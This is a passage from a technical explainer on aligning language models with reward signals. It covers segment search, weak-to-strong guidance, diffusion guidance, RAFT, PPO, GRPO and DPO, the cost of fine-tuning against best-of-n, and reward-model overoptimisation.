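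Segment search can use the same amount of generated text much more effectively than best-of-n. For a five-sentence caption, writing 30 candidates for each sentence and keeping the best one each time produces as much text as writing 30 complete captions. If the sentences were independent, a single complete caption would have a sentence that good, the best in 30, in all five places only about once in 24 million tries. But the search commits to each sentence before seeing the rest, so it can choose a good opening over a plain one that would have led to a better answer.

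CARDS also works in segments, but it redraws each one until its score is high enough. This made its answers less varied. Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each dialogue prompt and measured the overlap between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.86 for CARDS, compared with 0.29 for the base model and 0.24 for FaRMA, so CARDS wrote nearly the same answer every time. Average reward doesn't measure this repetition, because each answer can score well by itself.

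Another method rewrites parts of an answer but scores only complete answers. In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with the best of four complete answers. They pick a random point in it, keep everything before that point, and have the base model write a new ending. The new answer replaces the old one if it scores higher. If it scores lower, it may still replace the old one, with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the drop in score. When the setting that controls this probability is 1, they accept a drop of one standard deviation 37% of the time. Because the base model writes the endings, this procedure approaches the exact KL-penalised solution if it runs for long enough.

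On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge evaluates responses to general instructions, the method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5. That model had not been trained to follow instructions and often continues the prompt instead of answering it. Much of the gain may come from selecting outputs that try to answer the prompt, so a chatbot that already follows instructions would probably gain far less.

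### Steering a large model with two small ones

Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute, and many small models are available both before and after training on human preferences. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses two such versions to compute a reward for a larger model. The reward for a text is its log-probability under the tuned small model minus its log-probability under the untuned one. If tuning makes a phrase four times as likely, the phrase adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the reward.

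This score is also meaningful for unfinished text. By the ideal rule, β times the logarithm of $\pi^*(t\mid s)/\pi_0(t\mid s)$ equals $V(st)-V(s)$, the change in value from adding the token $t$. Summing these changes gives the value of the text so far, apart from a constant. The result is exact only if tuning the small model found the exact solution, and it is the value of the text if the small model finishes it, which doesn't happen here.

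The search works as follows:

1. Keep several unfinished texts, for example four.
2. Have the large model write several short continuations of each, for example four continuations of five tokens.
3. Score all 16 results with the two small models and keep the best four.
4. Repeat until the texts are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to steer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models won only about 10% of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. These gains are modest, and GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, but they show that a signal from a weaker model can be useful to a stronger one. The small models only have to pick the better of two continuations that the large model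 wrote.

The search only needs the large model to write text, so it also works through a commercial interface that hides token probabilities. An older variant, emulated fine-tuning, adds the difference between the two small models' log-probabilities to the large model's for each token, so all three models must share a vocabulary. When the strength of this adjustment was well chosen, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search at making film reviews positive, where swapping a few words is often enough. It did worse on summaries, where the right choice depends on longer passages.

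### Changing the model's internal state

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and computes the next token's probabilities from it. A small network can learn to predict the finished answer's reward from the hidden state, which gives a value estimate without a separate reward model.

A developer can steer with that network by changing the hidden state. The gradient $g$ of the predicted value is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the prediction fastest. Adding a multiple of it, $\alpha g$, to the hidden state before the model computes its probabilities favours many tokens at once. If a token's score is the dot product of its own vector $u_t$ and the hidden state, the score rises by $\alpha\,u_t\cdot g$, so the tokens whose vectors point most in the direction of $g$ gain the most. PPLM, an early example from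 2019, used gradients from classifiers of topic or tone instead of a reward learned from human preferences.

A large change to the hidden state can make it unlike any that occurs in normal text. The value network's predictions are unreliable for such states, and the later layers of the language model may not work properly. The text then becomes disjointed or repeats the same few words, even as the predicted value keeps rising.

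Einbinder and colleagues train such a network to predict whether an answer will end up safe, but they do not change the hidden state. Their method draws a token from the base model, accepts it if the predicted chance of a safe answer is above a threshold, and otherwise draws another. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, so harmless answers mostly stay the same.

Filtering tokens by a threshold also limits the damage from wrong value estimates, because an error changes the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. Under the exponential rule, errors of up to 0.1 in values between 0 and 1 can shift at most 5% of the next token's probability when 1/β is 1, but as much as 46% when 1/β is 10. For a prompt that the base model answers safely 90% of the time, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would interfere with at most 11% of the safe answers, and one with a threshold of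 0.2 with at most 3%. The 11% and 3% limits assume perfect value estimates, so a developer has to adjust the threshold using a separate set of safe answers.

In a test on a dataset of risky prompts, 76% of the base model's answers were harmless. The filter raised this to 93.5%, and controlled decoding with the same value network raised it to 79.5%. Adding large random errors to the network's estimates lowered the filter's result to 87.5% and left controlled decoding's unchanged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to controlled decoding, which ran at the weakest of the five strengths the researchers tried elsewhere. Weak steering has little effect, so errors can't reduce its benefit by much.

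### Images and text from diffusion models

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. The unfinished output is a noisy version of the whole image, so the reward can influence every part of it at every step.

The ideal rule carries over directly. At each step, the generator estimates the direction in which the noisy image $x$ would become more probable, which is the gradient of $\ln p(x)$. Steering adds the gradient of the value:

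$$\nabla\ln p^*(x)=\nabla\ln p(x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V(x)$$

Suppose an image's brightness is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reward equals the brightness, and β = 1. The exact solution shifts the mean to 1 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the extra push should be 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.1 when σ = 3, 0.5 when σ = 1, and 1 when σ = 0. The push is weak at first because the finished image is hard to predict from a very noisy one.

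For real images, the value is unknown, and an ordinary reward model has never been trained on noisy images. The usual workaround is to have the generator predict the finished image from the noisy one, score that prediction, and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the noisy image. This makes every step slower because the gradient must pass through both the reward model and the generator.

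Early predictions are blurry averages of the many images that could still appear. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to end up black (−1) or white (+1), and the reward is the square of its value, which favours contrast. The reward is 1 for every finished image but 0 for the early prediction, which is grey (0). The gradient there is also zero, so the reward gives no guidance.

Pushing an image strongly towards a higher score near the end of generation causes a different problem. The gradient shows which pixel changes raise the score, whether or not a viewer would notice or like them. The image can therefore score very well but have harsh colours, repeated textures or faint patterns that look like noise. Developers can avoid gradients by generating several images side by side, scoring the predicted final images at intervals, and replacing the less promising ones with copies of the more promising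 ones. Every image still comes from the generator's own steps, as in segment search for text.

Diffusion models for text often start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, in any order. Since there is no word halfway between "good" and "bad", the generator can't change a word slightly, the way an image generator can change a pixel. One solution is to give the reward model a blend of the candidate words' vectors, weighted by the generator's current probabilities. The gradient then estimates how much the score would rise if a given word became more likely in a given blank, and the generator raises the probabilities of the words that would help. But the reward model was trained on real words, so its scores for blends can be as unreliable as its scores for fragments. Filling all the blanks provisionally and scoring the complete draft avoids this problem, but it takes many more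 drafts to find out which word made the difference.

Filling several blanks at once can also make the text incoherent. A reward for naming a large American city may raise the probability of "New" in one blank and "Angeles" in the next, because each word is promising on its own. Filling fewer blanks per step gives the generator a chance to fit the second word to the first, but gives up some of the speed that makes these models attractive.

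## Fine-tuning on rankings, and when it costs less than sampling

Best-of-n and guided decoding leave the base model unchanged, so they require extra computation for every answer. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters once, and the model then produces better answers in a single attempt, using the same amount of computation per token as before.

### Training on selected outputs

The simplest procedure turns the winners of best-of-n into training data. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, describes a version called RAFT, also known as rejection sampling fine-tuning:

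1. The current model answers a set of prompts by best-of-n.
2. It trains on the winners as if people had written them.
3. The developer can repeat the process with the updated model.

The loss for each winning answer y is −ln π(y), which is lowest on average when the model reproduces the distribution of the winners. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, a model that learned best-of-4 perfectly would return C 34% of the time from a single sample, up from 10%.

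Repeating the process takes fewer samples than increasing n. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one sample from the base model scores no higher than $y$. If each round of fine-tuning imitates best-of-4 perfectly, that chance becomes $F(y)^4$ after one round and $F(y)^{16}$ after two, the same as for best-of-16. Two rounds use eight samples per prompt instead of 16, and three rounds match best-of-64 with 12. In practice, the imitation is imperfect and the errors build up from round to round.

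### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

Training on winners ignores everything the losing answers could teach. Reinforcement learning uses both:

1. The current model answers a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores the finished answers.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model.
4. It makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers more likely and those in worse-than-expected answers less likely.
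5. The updated model answers the next batch.

After the penalty, the reward for one output is

$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

An answer's reward is its score minus a penalty, which is β times the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the base model. The KL-penalised objective is the average of this reward over the fine-tuned model's outputs. Suppose an answer scores 2 and is now 22,000 times as likely as under the base model. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.5.

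The program can't trace the reward back through the text, because picking a token at random isn't a smooth operation. It estimates the direction of improvement from samples instead:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]$$

The number $b$ is a baseline, and $R(y)-b$ is called the advantage. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the estimate's average unchanged, but a good one makes the estimate much less noisy. If the rewards for a prompt's answers range from 7 to 9, a baseline of zero pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the worst, while a baseline of 8 pushes up only those with rewards above 8.

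PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the unfinished text. Because the prediction changes from token to token, PPO can credit particular parts of an answer. PPO also reuses each batch for several updates, and clips its objective to limit how far those updates move the model. With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, if a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it, raising that probability above 12% doesn't improve the objective further when the token's advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 8% when the advantage is negative.

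All this takes a lot of memory, because the program may have to hold four models at once: the model being trained, the base model, the reward model and the value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, doesn't use a value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO treats good and bad sentences in the same answer alike. It also usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from each reward.

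The original GRPO then divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is a drawback when a reward model's scores are bunched together. Two answers that score 4.48 and 4.47 get advantages of 1 and −1, just as if they had scored 9 and 1, so the model learns as much from a meaningless difference as from a large one.

### InstructGPT and an open reproduction

OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback could train a model to follow instructions in general. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) outlines its three stages: fine-tuning on answers written by people, training a reward model on human rankings of different answers, and using PPO to train against that reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original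 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison includes the effects of both fine-tuning on human answers and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much PPO added.

For several years, researchers outside OpenAI found its results hard to reproduce. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the pipeline from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* with public models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and released all the code. They fine-tuned each model on 116,722 human summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on 92,858 comparisons, and ran PPO for a million generated summaries. They repeated the training with four random seeds to check that the results were stable.

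Performance improved with model size at every stage. The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was 63%, 67% and 69%, from smallest to largest. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the smallest models overoptimised and won less than 20% of the time, even though their reward had gone up. The smallest reward model was a poor guide from the start, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons.

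Much of the paper concerns small programming details that can ruin a training run. For example, the reward model learns to score a summary only at the token that marks its end. A summary without that token has no meaningful score, so the program gives it a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the summarization model to finish within the length limit.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi^*(y)=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

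$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi$, turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

$$\ln\left(1+\exp\left(-\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)\right)$$

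Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose that partway through training the log-probabilities of one pair are as follows:

| Answer | Base model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −37 | +3 |
| Rejected | −38 | −45 | −7 |

The difference between the changes is 10. With β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is 1, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. At the start of training, when the trained model and the base model were identical, the gap was 0 and the loss was 0.69. With β = 0.5, a difference of 2 would give the same loss of 0.31, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model.

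The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 7 and the rejected one's by 17, the loss would still be 0.31, even though the preferred answer would be about 1,100 times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones no rater has seen. Huang and colleagues found that the implied rewards of preferred and rejected answers both tended to fall in their own DPO runs. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Polish language model with DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the base model.

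DPO's implied reward can also be less accurate than an ordinary reward model. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons in the same order, and DPO had lower accuracy on held-out comparisons at all three model sizes. They suggest this is because a reward model can change a score by adjusting its last layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. On RM-Bench, however, DPO models did slightly better than scalar reward models.

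### Image generators

The DPO loss requires the probability of each output, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model because it has no token probabilities to multiply. Diffusion-DPO, from 2023, uses the model's denoising error instead. It adds noise to both images in a comparison, has the model predict that noise, and measures how much smaller the error is than the original model's. Training makes this improvement larger for the preferred image than for the rejected one. If the error is 0.02 lower than the original model's on the preferred image and 0.01 higher on the rejected one, the improvements differ by 0.03. This difference, multiplied by a large constant, replaces the reward gap in the loss.

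*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) introduces GRAFT, a framework for training on selected images. It needs only finished images and their scores. GRAFT builds on an old statistical method that accepts each image with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The distribution of accepted images is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. In the A, B, C example with β = 1, this rule accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The accepted outputs are 28% A, 38% B and 34% C, as in the table in the opening section.

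With a small β, the rule rejects nearly all the images, so developers usually keep a fixed share of them, as best-of-n does. The paper proves that keeping a fixed share also solves the KL-penalised objective, but for a different reward. For best-of-n without ties, the multiplier $n u^{n-1}$ from earlier corresponds to a reward of $(n-1)\ln u$ with β = 1, where $u$ is the output's percentile. Training on winners therefore optimises for a reward that depends only on rank, not on the gaps between the original scores.

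### Which method works best

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, using the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and the same reward models. They tried three values for each of three settings per method, which took more than 3,500 training runs. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model on 200 prompts.

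| Method | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Training on selected outputs | 68% | 58% |
| DPO, with new comparisons during training | 69% | 69% |
| Plain reinforcement learning with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so the top methods are hard to rank, but PPO clearly did worse than GRPO on summaries. The judge was 70% accurate, so if its errors were random, even a model that was always better would have a measured win rate of about 70%. GRPO's 75% may be due to chance, these pairs may have been easy to judge, or the judge and reward model, both Gemma models, may share a bias.

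PPO did better than DPO in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). The researchers trained four models against one reward model, using 7,500 real user prompts. They drew the DPO pairs from the model they were training. The table shows average scores on seven tests of chat, creative writing, instruction-following and knowledge.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
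|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |

All four models had first trained on about 6,000 answers written by Google's Gemini. Without that step, PPO lowered the average score of the pretrained Qwen model from 11.9 to 8.3, while GRPO raised it to 33.5. PPO may need more careful tuning than the other methods, in which case an equal tuning budget puts it at a disadvantage.

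**Fresh samples.** Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. As the model changes, the comparisons don't include its new mistakes. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying how often they sampled new answers from the current model for DPO training. A reward model ranked the answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair.

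GPT-4o judged the results on two sets of general instructions:

| Method | New answers from the current model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 updates | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every update | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers made a much larger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. *Humanline* (2025) also cites a matching result, that PPO on a fixed dataset performs about as well as offline DPO. It is unclear why DPO trailed GRPO by five points in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues but not here, because the two teams used different reward models, prompts and settings.

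Fresh samples help little if the model almost never writes the answer the developer wants. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested ways to make a model follow a supplied text even when it contradicted what the model had learned. GRPO brought small gains, fine-tuning on examples brought moderate ones, and DPO brought the largest. If the wanted answer turns up 1% of the time, a group of eight samples contains it about 8% of the time, and the other groups contain nothing to reinforce. Ready-made preference pairs always include the wanted answer.

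**Data quality.** *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that PPO beat DPO with the same models and data, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts that gain at 2.5%, compared with 8% from better preference data. A poor reward model can cancel PPO's advantage. PPO did no better than DPO when the Bielik team used it with a Polish reward model they had built themselves.

Changing the loss formula seems to matter least. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. SimPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends as the default for most developers, was 11.5 points worse. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, two points ahead of DPO. The tests used automatic answer checks instead of a reward model, and part of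 the reversal came from how well the models followed the required answer format, so the ranking may not carry over to chat.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that PPO training takes four to eight times as much computing as the simpler methods. Offline DPO is the obvious choice for a developer who has good comparisons but few GPUs. A developer with a trustworthy reward model and more computing power is likely to get better results from GRPO, or from DPO with regular fresh samples. Training on selected outputs is a sensible first attempt because it needs little beyond ordinary fine-tuning software.

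### When training pays for itself

Fine-tuning costs less than best-of-n once the model has answered enough queries. The break-even number is the training cost divided by the extra cost that best-of-n adds to each query:

$$N=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{(n-1)\,c_{\text{sample}}+n\,c_{\text{score}}}$$

The sample price is multiplied by n − 1 because the fine-tuned model also has to write one answer. Suppose, using invented prices, that training costs $5,000, a sample $0.002 and a score $0.0005. Best-of-16 adds 15 × $0.002 + 16 × $0.0005 = $0.038 per query, so training breaks even at about 130,000 queries.

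| Method replaced | Extra cost per query | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | $0.008 | 625,000 |
| Best-of-16 | $0.038 | 132,000 |
| Best-of-64 | $0.158 | 32,000 |

A service with 100,000 queries a day would recover the cost of fine-tuning in less than two days if the fine-tuned model replaced best-of-16 sampling. An internal tool with 100 queries a day would take three and a half years, and its developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

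Training costs vary widely. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that training only a small set of added parameters on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, takes 11 hours for ordinary fine-tuning and 33 hours for DPO. At an assumed $3 an hour, the DPO run would cost about $100 and pay for itself after 2,600 queries, not counting the cost of obtaining the comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 larger GPUs for most of their runs. At the same assumed price per GPU, $5,000 would cover 42 hours on all 40.

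Fine-tuning usually takes more than one run. Trying three values for each of three settings, as Spangher and colleagues did, takes 27 runs. At $5,000 each, those runs would raise the break-even number for best-of-16 to 3.6 million queries. Developers can save money by testing settings on shorter runs or smaller models.

The formula also holds only if the fine-tuned model is as good as the sampling it replaces. In WebGPT, best-of-64 improved the answers more than reinforcement learning did. If the fine-tuned model needed best-of-4 to match the base model's best-of-16, each query would save only $0.030, and the break-even point would rise to 167,000 queries. But fine-tuning may let a small model replace a much larger one, as InstructGPT did for GPT-3, and then it saves money even compared with a single answer from the larger model.

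### Reasons other than cost

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers it, while best-of-n works with any model that can answer the same prompt several times.

Best-of-n also makes it easy to change the reward. A developer who discovers that the reward model scores long answers too highly can replace it the same day, but would have to retrain a fine-tuned model. If the criteria change every month, each round of fine-tuning has to reach its break-even number within a month.

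Training for one purpose can damage other abilities. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only on chat prompts, its accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 47% to 35%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57%. With best-of-n, a developer can use the reward model for chat and turn it off for mathematics.

Fine-tuning also tends to make a model's outputs less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the next token, which is zero when only one token is possible and 2.3 nats when ten are equally likely. On mathematics tasks, entropy fell sharply with both GRPO and regularly refreshed DPO, and adding a bonus for high entropy did not reliably fix this. Entropy fell less on chat tasks, where a reward model gave the scores. In the worst case, the model repeats itself whatever the prompt. Spangher and colleagues show one summary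 that consists of the fragment "increa" over and over.

Low variety makes later sampling less useful, since 16 nearly identical answers offer little to choose from. Best-of-n also narrows the range of answers, but it can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, a limit that fine-tuning doesn't have.

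## When the reward keeps rising and quality falls

Best-of-n, guided decoding and fine-tuning all favour outputs with high scores, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the item's value the most.

### Selecting for errors

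Suppose a score $s$ is the true quality $q$ plus a random error $e$ that has nothing to do with quality, and that both follow bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected quality of an output from its score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The bars mark averages over the base model's outputs. If error and quality have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so half of the apparent gain is real. For example, if each has a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest-scoring of 64 outputs then scores about 3.3 points above average, but its true quality is only about 1.7 points above average. With a perfect reward model, the selected output's quality would be 2.3 points above average.

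Under these assumptions, however, more selection always improves the output, although quality rises only half as much as the score. Quality can fall only if the errors are of a different kind.

Rare, large errors are enough to make quality fall while the reward rises. An earlier example described one such error, a quirk that earned an output an undeserved top score. In this example, quality follows the same bell curve as before, and the reward model is perfect except that one output in 1,000 has such a quirk. These outputs are of average quality, which counts as zero here.

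| n | Chance that a quirky output wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.20 |
| 128 | 12% | 2.28 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.19 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 1.17 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.06 |

At n = 4,096, the winner is barely better than a single unselected output. If the quirk also made outputs worse than average, the winner would end up worse than an unselected output.

Errors can also grow as outputs become less like the reward model's training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the longer answer is always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Steering then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and at some point the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues believe this type of failure caused most of the decline in their own experiments.

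### The 2022 experiments

Measuring the decline precisely takes far more human judgements than anyone could afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They steered a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score, which they treated as the true reward. They set the base model's average gold score to zero.

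The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they fitted one formula to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model becomes unreliable. (This β is different from the penalty weight β in the KL-penalised objective.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Its predictions held up when they then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

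To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope of the curve, $\alpha-2\beta d$, to zero. This gives

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gain returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is twice its value at the peak and the number of nats is four times as large. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at $d$ = 2, which is 4 nats or an n of about 147.

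| n | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 60,000 samples would give roughly the same quality as four. The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at 64 samples instead of 147 loses only about 1% of the gain and saves more than half of the computing. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should choose a smaller n.

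For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$, and the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the reward equals $\beta d$. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again only for illustration, the peak is at $d$ = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a reward of 1.8. The formula can't be right very close to the base model, where its slope would be infinite.

PPO needed a much larger KL distance from the base model than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and its quality also began to fall at a larger distance. A safe KL distance for one method therefore can't be used to predict a safe distance for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more similar. PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores but eventually reached a higher gold score.

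### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave better results, and in both methods β fell smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues warn that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted their finding that larger reward models need about as many comparisons as small ones to do much better than chance.

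In a comparison of only two sizes of language model, the larger one, with 6 billion parameters, did not overoptimise sooner than the usual one. It gained less from steering because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

The KL penalty made training settle closer to the base model, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, and a developer could get the same gold score by ending the run sooner. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends heavily on the training settings, and they tested only PPO.

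Fresh comparisons should help more. If a developer splits the same total distance into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra reward of $\beta d\ln k$. In the illustration above, a second round would raise the peak reward from 1.8 to 3.0. A gain that large is hard to believe, since the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as reliable as the first and that each round starts with the same quick improvement. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

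Their experiments also measure only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. The gold model's labels contained no random mistakes or errors from fatigue. With real raters, the biases described earlier create another gap between the labels and what people want, and a developer can overoptimise for the labels too.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model and so no rising score to watch. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods got worse at larger KL distances in much the same way as ordinary RLHF. Quality often started to fall before the model had finished one pass through the comparisons.

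The DPO loss can keep falling even while the preferred answers become less likely, so developers can't rely on it to detect a drop in quality. A developer who evaluates the model only after a full pass through the data may therefore miss its best version. Saving several versions during the first pass requires little more than disk space.

### How much error the best method can avoid

Theory from 2025 connects the damage to how often the base model already writes good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call this coverage and define it for a target distribution $\pi^*$, which here can be any distribution with a high true reward:

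$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and the target is the same model with its wrong answers removed, each correct answer is 100 times as likely under the target, so $C$ = 100. A high $C$ therefore means poor coverage. The paper measures the reward model's quality by its average squared error on the base model's outputs, $\varepsilon^2$.

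Huang and colleagues prove that whatever method a developer uses to sample and score outputs, there are cases in which its true reward falls short of the target's by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C$ = 100 and ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25, because an average over the base model's outputs can hide a large error in a few of them. If all of the error is in the 1% of answers that are correct, the error on those answers is 0.1/√0.01 = 1, the whole length of the scale. The reward model could then give every correct answer a score of 0 and still look accurate on average.

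Another weakness of best-of-n is that it can make an output up to n times as likely, so the average squared error on the outputs it returns can be as high as $n\varepsilon^2$, and the typical error as high as $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. With ε = 0.05, the typical error can reach 0.1 at n = 4, 0.4 at n = 64, and the whole scale at n = 400. A larger n also makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, but this benefit shrinks as n grows, while the possible error keeps increasing.

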